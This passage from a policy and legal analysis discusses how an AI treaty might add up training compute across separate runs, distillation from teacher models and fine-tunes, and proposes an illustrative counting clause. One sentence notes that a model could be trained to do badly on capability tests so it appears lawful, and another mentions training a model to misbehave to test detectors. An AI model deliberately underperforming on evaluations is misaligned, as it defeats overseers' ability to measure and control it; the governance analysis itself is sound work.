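DeepSeek's requests allegedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would produce reasoning traces even if the originals were hidden. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic detected it, and it redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee, according to the law and policy site Just Security.

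The figures rose in September, when Anthropic put the exchanges at nearly 200 million and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI (Zhipu) among the developers responsible, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), OpenAI claimed to have blocked an attempt to obtain its models' hidden reasoning, and traced some of it to people connected with Moonshot.

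VOA reports that Moonshot denied that distillation explained the performance of its Kimi K3 model and credited changes in the model's design. That reply leaves open whether Moonshot's staff had used Claude, which a tribunal would have to consider separately from what caused the improvement. Anthropic's account records are strongest on who queried Claude, but someone must also prove that Claude's answers were used to train a particular model. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and it published a summary of its evidence, not the underlying records.

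The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The review found researchers using American models to write answers and code for training smaller domestic ones. This evidence comes from the people doing the work, but the newspaper notes that distillation is not illegal and is common elsewhere, so they had little reason to hide it. If a treaty counted teacher models toward its limit, researchers would probably stop mentioning them in papers.

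Delays at the Chinese companies are weaker, indirect evidence. A person familiar with Z.AI's work told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay its next large model, according to The Business Times. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that such safeguards mainly affect post-training for intermediate releases, while limits on computing power matter more for the pre-training of a new flagship. If he is right, the teacher model contributes most in the stage that uses the fewest FLOP.

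If Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges with Claude averaged 2,000 tokens, training a model the size of its K2 on them once would take about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP. That is an eighth of the level at which the Scher draft requires a report, and less than 0.1 per cent of the training compute Moonshot later added to K2 to make K2.5. Anthropic argues that distillation at scale still requires advanced chips, which is more plausible for reinforcement learning on tasks that Claude had written than for one pass over its answers. Counting a model's whole training history would add Claude's training compute, but the developer accused of using Claude would have no way to know that figure.

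Governments have so far treated distillation as a dispute over property and trade. In July 2026, US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators in Chengdu that collecting model outputs could in some cases be intellectual property theft. An American official quoted in The Straits Times said the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting against theft, but committed to nothing specific. Later that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and trade blacklisting would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that crossed the line into theft. American authorities publicly accused Chinese companies in September. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres but did not address distillation.

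An inspector under the Scher draft would have evidence that Anthropic lacked, because a state must provide the training data for any run above 10^22 FLOP. The inspector could compare that data with records of the teacher model's outputs. If a student model were trained with fewer FLOP, the state would report neither the run nor its data.

### Controlling the technique

A treaty could restrict distillation directly without changing how it counts FLOP. Under the Scher draft, the Coalition Technical Body could leave distillation off its list of approved techniques or allow it only with certain teacher models. The student in the original case, at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, would then need an approved method as well as a lawful FLOP total, and inspectors could refuse it without deciding how much of the teacher's compute to count toward that total. The draft also restricts research that would "dramatically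 reduce the computational resources required" to develop systems approaching superintelligence. That could cover research on better distillation methods, but hardly the use of existing ones.

However, the list applies only above 10^22 FLOP, so it would probably miss models like those distilled from R1. Banning all distillation would also conflict with the draft's aim of preserving safe uses of AI. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions for customers, as Anthropic acknowledges, and a small model that reads medical scans could need a large teacher. Approving particular teachers would preserve more of these uses than a ban.

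Restricting access to the teacher model could limit distillation into smaller students. Operators of large models in monitored data centres could limit bulk collection of outputs, keep full probabilities and reasoning traces private, and retain records for inspectors. Anthropic describes detecting distillation from many similar requests across coordinated accounts, although one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed these requests with ordinary customers' traffic. A treaty could require these controls of anyone operating a model above the limit, but they would not prevent distillation from a teacher whose parameters are already public.

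## A test a tribunal could apply

The Scher draft would have a tribunal decide whether several computations are one training run, but gives it no criteria for doing so. Other bodies of law rely on six kinds of fact to treat formally separate acts as one, and each kind has a counterpart in AI training.

| Fact | Law that relies on it | Evidence in a training case |
|---|---|---|
| The runs share a lineage | The AI laws of the EU, California and Illinois | Saved checkpoints, and records of the parameters each run started from |
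| One person controls or coordinates them | The OECD rule on related builders | Ownership records, contracts, shared staff and code |
| Someone planned the later run before the earlier one | The binding commitment and end result tests in American tax law | Budgets, chip reservations, internal messages, the training schedule |
| The runs are close in time | The nuclear test treaties, and the American presumption about company splits | Data-centre logs |
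| Each run contributes a real share of the final model | American and European rules on assembling goods | FLOP totals, and tests of the model before and after each run |
| One run makes little sense without the other | The interdependence test in American tax law | Releases, customers, and how well each checkpoint works alone |

Shared lineage deserves the most weight. The limit exists to restrict how capable a model becomes, and earlier training affects a later model mainly through the parameters passed on to it. The developer's intent deserves less weight because two models can have identical parameters even if one came from a secret plan and the other from a change of mind.

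### Proving the facts

Lineage is easy to prove when the developer declares its runs. A hash is a short code computed from a model's parameters, and it changes if anyone alters them. If the developer gives inspectors the hashes of each run's starting and final parameters, the inspectors can match June's starting point to January's result without seeing the parameters.

AI chips might eventually keep this record. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes security processors that would count the computation behind each intermediate result and pass the count on in a "receipt". An inspector could trace the receipts back to the random starting values and add up every FLOP on the way. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of training among mechanisms not yet good enough for governance. Scher and colleagues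 think secure versions are probably two to five years away. Until then, a tribunal would depend on logs, checkpoints that inspectors collected, and reruns of the declared work.

Undeclared runs are much harder to find. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect only data centres of about 10,000 H100s or more, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with no unusual cooling. Those 100 chips could complete the January run in about 140 days. The Scher draft therefore protects whistleblowers and voids any contract term that would silence them. It also allows challenge inspections of suspected sites, but only if the Executive Council agrees by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory.

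Timing is weak evidence of whether computation belongs to one run or several. Under Article IV of the draft, the Technical Body can pause a worrying run until it is safe for "the training run to proceed". If a state halts a run for exceeding a threshold, the run may "resume" with approval. In both cases, the draft treats the computation after the interruption as part of the same run.

A tribunal could measure each run's contribution by its share of the total FLOP, which inspectors can read from the records, or by its effect on capability, which requires testing the checkpoints from before and after the run. Under a training limit, unlike under the trade rules on assembly, a small contribution is a reason to ignore a run altogether.

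### Deciding a case on the existing words

Without a rule on aggregation, a tribunal applying the Scher draft could fairly treat two computations as one run if the later one continued from the earlier one's parameters and the developer had planned both before the earlier one began. In that case, the phrase "computational process" can describe a single interrupted piece of work. It can also cover sites that exchange updates, and experts that a single developer designed to fit together.

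The other facts would help prove the plan, such as whether the developer released the January model before June and whether it kept the same staff and code.

If the developer did not decide on the June run until May, the tribunal should count the runs separately, because the developer could not have known from the text that the total mattered. This outcome serves the limit's purpose poorly, and negotiators can fix it only by changing the treaty's wording.

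### Three kinds of rule

A purpose test would count runs as one if the developer split them mainly to stay below the limit. An effect test would ask whether the finished model is as capable as one that an unlawful run would have produced. An arithmetic rule would add up all the FLOP used on one lineage within a fixed period, such as 24 months. The table applies all three to five cases under the 10^24 limit, assuming that the treaty bans any combined total above it.

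| Case | Purpose test | Effect test | 24-month sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two runs of 6 × 10^23 on one model, split to avoid the limit | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| The same runs, but the developer decided on the later one after releasing the model | Lawful | Breach | Breach |
| The same runs, unplanned, with 25 months between them | Lawful | Breach | Lawful |
| A model of 9.95 × 10^23, which a stranger fine-tunes with 6 × 10^21 | Lawful | Probably lawful | Breach, at 1.001 × 10^24 |
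| One run of 5 × 10^23 with a method four times as efficient | Lawful | Breach | Lawful |

The purpose test fails when the developer has no plan or hides it. It also favours developers that avoid writing down their plans, because an honest planning memo is the best evidence against the developer that wrote it.

The effect test gives results closest to what the drafters want, but nobody can apply it before training, when a developer needs to know the answer. Its result can also change after training. Scher and colleagues point out that a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better on an important test. A model could therefore become unlawful without any further training. A developer could also make an unlawful model appear lawful by training it to do badly on the tests.

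The 24-month sum is simple, but a developer can evade it by training slowly. A developer who trained a model steadily at 4.9 × 10^23 FLOP a year would use 9.8 × 10^23 in any 24 months and never break the rule. After ten years the model would have received 4.9 × 10^24, almost five times the limit. The rule also applies to the stranger's fine-tune, even though it hardly changes the model.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) found a similar trade-off in how states might decide to relax a training limit. Conditions that accurately measure risk tend to be hard to verify, and companies with money at stake will try to satisfy the wording of any condition, whatever its intent. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but developers can use the time before it to prepare for training. Finke would put accuracy ahead of verifiability when relaxing a limit. A test for breach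 should probably put verifiability first, because an accused state needs to be able to check the finding and others need to believe it.

### A combined clause

The clause below applies an arithmetic test, with no time limit, where parameters pass from one run to another. It applies a purpose test only where a connected developer passes on a model's outputs instead of its parameters. This illustrative wording was written for this reference and does not come from any treaty or published draft. "Strict Threshold" means 10^24 FLOP, as in the Scher draft. The clause assumes that the separate post-training ceiling no longer applies to models trained after the treaty began.

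> **Counting several training runs (illustrative)**
>
> 1. A model's training compute is the sum of all FLOP used to produce its parameters, starting from their random initial values. Each operation counts once, and still counts after any lapse of time or change of site, owner, name or network size.
>
> 2. No Party shall conduct training that brings a model's training compute above the Strict Threshold, or permit anyone in its jurisdiction to conduct such training or knowingly supply parameters for it.
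>
> 3. If one model trains on another's outputs, the training compute of both counts together if (a) the same person, affiliated persons or persons with a common plan trained them, and (b) a principal purpose of training them separately was to keep either below a threshold.
>
> 4. A tribunal may infer that purpose from the design and timing of the training. Once the complaining Party shows shared control or a common plan, and that one model trained on the other's outputs, the responding Party must explain why the training was divided, using records made before the later training began.
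>
> 5. The sum leaves out:
> (a) training by a person who, together with affiliates, adds no more than 10^22 FLOP in total to a model that someone else trained, unless that person acts under a common plan with others;
> (b) up to 10^23 FLOP of training that the Technical Body approves as safety research, as long as nobody deploys the resulting model or uses it to train another;
> (c) training that left neither parameters nor training data in the model.
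>
> 6. A Party does not breach this Article by permitting training that inspectors approved after receiving a complete and accurate record of the training that had already contributed to the model.
>
> 7. A model that existed when this Agreement entered into force may be trained further until its training compute reaches the Strict Threshold or it has received 10^23 FLOP of further training in total, whichever allows more.
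>
> 8. Once the Executive Council finds that someone trained a model in breach of this Article, no Party shall permit anyone to train a model on its parameters or outputs.
>
> 9. A breach occurs when the sum first exceeds the Strict Threshold. It does not make earlier training unlawful, and it raises the presumption in Article II only if the training continues after a warning from the Technical Body.

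Paragraph 1 settles most of the disputed cases. It counts the January and June runs as one, whether or not anyone planned them together. It also combines the training runs of experts that a developer merges, and it counts their shared starting model once.

Under the ordinary rule on composite breaches, the breach would date from the first run. Paragraph 9 sets a later date, which negotiators are free to do because the International Law Commission's articles give way to a special rule in a treaty. Under the same paragraph, a developer who stops when warned is not presumed to be aiming at superintelligence, so a mistake in adding up its runs does not become a legal argument for an airstrike.

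### Intent and the burden of proof

Under the main rule, the complaining state must show that the later model contains parameters from the earlier one and that the runs together exceed the limit. It does not have to prove intent. A gap between two runs on the same parameters does not affect the result, so no one has to explain it.

Purpose matters only for models linked by distillation, because counting every teacher's training run together with its students' would cover far too much. A tribunal could judge purpose from the design of the training, as in the *Whaling* case, without deciding what anyone privately thought. If a teacher was just below the limit, trained one student and had no other use, that would support counting the two runs as one. A teacher with its own customers would not support this.

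Developers train models all the time, so two runs a month apart prove little by themselves. The burden of explaining the division should shift to the accused state only after the complaining state proves a link through outputs and either shared control or a plan. The accused state would then have to produce budgets, test results or approvals from before the later run, since anyone can invent a business reason afterwards. The complaining state would not have to prove that the developer knew the division was illegal. Ratzlaf's conviction was reversed over that requirement.

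Splitting the burden this way goes further than international courts usually go, but not as far as the farm-export rule that makes a state disprove a subsidy. The International Court of Justice normally expects a state to prove the facts it alleges. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, the Court accepted that a state may struggle to prove what happened in territory another state controls. It therefore allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

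A tribunal could apply the same approach to missing checkpoints. If a developer deleted its own records after inspectors asked for them, and the finished model closely resembled the earlier one, the tribunal could infer that the finished model came from the earlier one. It should not draw that inference against someone who downloaded a public model whose maker never published its training compute. In that case, the Technical Body could publish an estimate for everyone to use.

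### What the safe harbours protect

*Small fine-tunes.* The allowance of 10^22 FLOP is enough to train a network with 32 billion active parameters on about 52 billion tokens, which covers nearly all ordinary adaptation of public models. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, opposed counting post-training at all. They thought this had no empirical basis and was impractical, partly because fine-tuning used so little compute compared with pre-training. That is still a good reason to ignore small fine-tunes, but it no longer applies to all later training, since Cursor put about three times as much compute into Composer 2 as went into its base model.

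The allowance leaves a gap. A hundred unconnected people could each add 10^22 FLOP to the previous person's version, and nobody would count the resulting total of 10^24 FLOP. If they coordinated, all of it would count under the exception for a common plan.

*Safety research.* Researchers sometimes train a copy of a model to misbehave to check whether their tests detect it. If they started from a model of 9.8 × 10^23 FLOP and added 4 × 10^22, the copy's total of 1.02 × 10^24 would exceed the limit. The safe harbour permits this with approval. Because someone could steal the copy, the clause caps the added training and counts it if anyone later deploys the copy or builds on it.

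*Abandoned runs.* Developers need not count work they discarded after a failure, or trials they rejected while searching for good settings. The safe harbour would not cover a run that passed 10^24 FLOP on its own before the developer deleted it, because a model above the limit existed at that point.

A state that disclosed a model's whole lineage and received advance approval should be able to rely on that approval, even if a tribunal would later have counted the runs differently. If the developer left out a run, the approval gives no protection. For this to work, the Scher draft's reporting duty would have to cover the compute already used to train the starting checkpoint.

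### One programme, three companies

Suppose company A trains a model with 7 × 10^23 FLOP in one member state. Its affiliate B loads the final checkpoint in another member state and trains it for another 100 days, using 5 × 10^23 FLOP. An unrelated company C, in a third member state, then trains a student model from random parameters on the outputs of B's model, using 2 × 10^23 FLOP. B reports its own training to the inspectors but omits A's.

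The parameters of B's finished model took 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to produce, so the model is over the limit under paragraph 1. The total would be the same if B had bought the checkpoint from a developer with no affiliation to it.

B had room for 3 × 10^23 FLOP when it started. Training at a steady speed, it used this up on day 60, and B's state was in breach from then until training stopped on day 100. The inspectors' approval gives B's state no defence, because it was based on an incomplete record. Without a warning from the Technical Body, the breach raises no presumption that B was aiming at superintelligence.

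A's run remains lawful. Whether A's state is in breach depends on what A knew when it handed over the checkpoint. If A and B had agreed on both runs, or A had seen B's plan for another 5 × 10^23 FLOP, then A knowingly supplied parameters for training that would exceed the limit. A's state would then be in breach for permitting this, like B's state, from day 60 of B's run, because nothing unlawful had happened before that day. If A expected B to use only 10^23 FLOP to adapt the model for customers, A's state has committed no breach. Affiliation between A and B makes A's knowledge easier to infer but does not prove it.

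Only C's own 2 × 10^23 FLOP count, because its student contains none of B's parameters and C shared neither control nor a plan with A or B. A whole-history rule would have put the student at 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP and C's state in breach for something C could not have checked. C must stop using B's outputs once the Executive Council finds that B's model was unlawful, but it may keep a student it had already finished in good faith. If C had started from a copy of B's parameters, its model's total would have been 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP and its state would have been in breach from the first step.

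The date would be different under the current Scher text. B's run came after the model's pre-training, so it would pass the post-training ceiling of 10^23 FLOP on day 20, regardless of what A had done. Under the other published limits, which start at 10^25 FLOP, the whole programme would be lawful.

Proof could still fail, because B's total is too close to the limit for estimates with the EU's 30 per cent margin.

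### Objections

Developers and their governments need to know before a run starts whether it is lawful. Under paragraph 1 they can find out by adding the planned FLOP to the recorded total. The legality of distillation by connected companies is less certain, because terms such as "principal purpose" are open to interpretation, and a company can be sure only by asking inspectors first. The Scher draft sets no deadline for inspectors to answer, so a treaty that adopted the clause should require a reasoned answer within a fixed time. A clear test also helps enforcement. Finke expects great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations, and a state that lost under a vague test could more easily persuade others that the tribunal had invented the rule.

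Companies that build on other people's models will object that the clause applies to every user of every public model. The allowance for small fine-tunes answers most of this objection, because anyone who exceeds it already has to report a run under the draft, except people who divide their work into several small runs. The clause would still restrict larger users of models close to the limit. If a developer released a model at 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP, nobody could add a substantial amount of training to it. Developers would therefore have a reason to stop earlier, perhaps at 8 × 10^23, to leave their customers some room. The best public models would then be less capable, which the drafters would probably accept more readily than the companies.

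Judges may lack the technical knowledge to decide whether two runs are connected, but the clause depends mostly on facts that engineers can establish, such as which checkpoint a run loaded and how many operations it used. The International Court of Justice has appointed its own experts before, for example to report on the coastline in a boundary case between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. Under Article XI of the Scher draft, the Executive Council can ask the Technical Body for documents and closed technical sessions. Finke's discussion of expert councils suggests asking them narrow questions, because states will disagree with experts who rule on a broad question such as overall risk. A tribunal should likewise ask its experts about checkpoints and chip logs, and decide for itself what counts as a common plan. Courts may need to learn about training compute anyway, since *The Role of Compute Thresholds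 for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) suggests that judges could use it as a sign of how foreseeable a harm was in a negligence case.

Algorithmic progress is a more serious problem for any sum of compute across runs. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency. At that rate, a run of 6 × 10^23 FLOP now and another in two years would together equal up to 6 × 10^24 FLOP today if the improvement applied fully to an existing model, but their sum is 1.2 × 10^24. Sudden advances are worse. For example, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

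A tribunal can't correct for this by reading the limit more broadly, because the same problem affects a model trained in one run. Pistillo and colleagues would treat a compute threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny and would update it over time. But under a treaty that uses the threshold as a ban, the response has to be a lower limit. That would make inspection harder, since Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the relevant amount of compute shrinks, hidden facilities will be the first thing inspectors can no longer control. A lower limit would also leave some lawful models above it, so negotiators would have to extend the allowance in paragraph 7 to them.

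### Limiting speed or cluster size instead

Drafters could avoid much of the argument by limiting how fast anyone may compute. An inspector can count the chips in a building and work out their maximum speed without knowing what they have been used for. Three of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such a limit. The last column shows how long a developer computing at the speed limit would take to reach the total FLOP that the same proposal bans.

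| Proposal | Limit on speed or cluster size | Approximate number of H100s | Time to reach the FLOP ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s outside monitored facilities | 16 | 2 years, to 10^24 |
| Miotti | 10^19 FLOP per second | 10,000 | 3.2 years, to 10^27 |
| Aguirre | 10^20 FLOP per second | 100,000 | 116 days, to 10^27 |

The training times for Miotti and Aguirre assume that chips run at full theoretical speed, so real training would take longer. Miotti's speed limit happens to match the computing speed of the smallest data centre that satellites reliably detect, so a breach would be comparatively easy to notice.

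A limit on computing speed doesn't limit the total computation used to train a model. A developer that trained one model without a break for a year at Aguirre's maximum speed could perform more than 3 × 10^27 FLOP, over three times his limit on the total. His proposal therefore needs both limits, and applying the limit on the total still requires deciding which runs to add together. A speed limit alone would avoid that question only if states accepted any total that a developer reached slowly enough.

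Cluster limits also have an aggregation problem, since someone must decide when chips in different places form one cluster. The Scher draft treats chips as one cluster if they share a site, if fast connections link them, or if their owners network them to work together. Eight separate sites with 16 H100s each could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three months if their owners trained one model together. Developers have already trained a large model over ordinary internet connections. Inspectors would have to find eight small installations and prove that they were linked.

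Setting the speed low enough to protect a limit of 10^24 would also stop ordinary use of AI. The chips that train models also run them for customers, and a data centre that serves millions of people needs far more than 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues therefore allow larger clusters in monitored facilities. They also let the Technical Body restrict the chips' speed or the connections between them, so that the chips can run models but can't easily train them.

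In the three-company programme, B needed only about 117 H100s. Their combined speed is far below the speeds Miotti and Aguirre would ban and barely above the speed at which Miotti would require a licence. The Scher draft would have required B to keep those chips in a monitored facility, where inspectors could have asked for the history of A's checkpoint before the run began.
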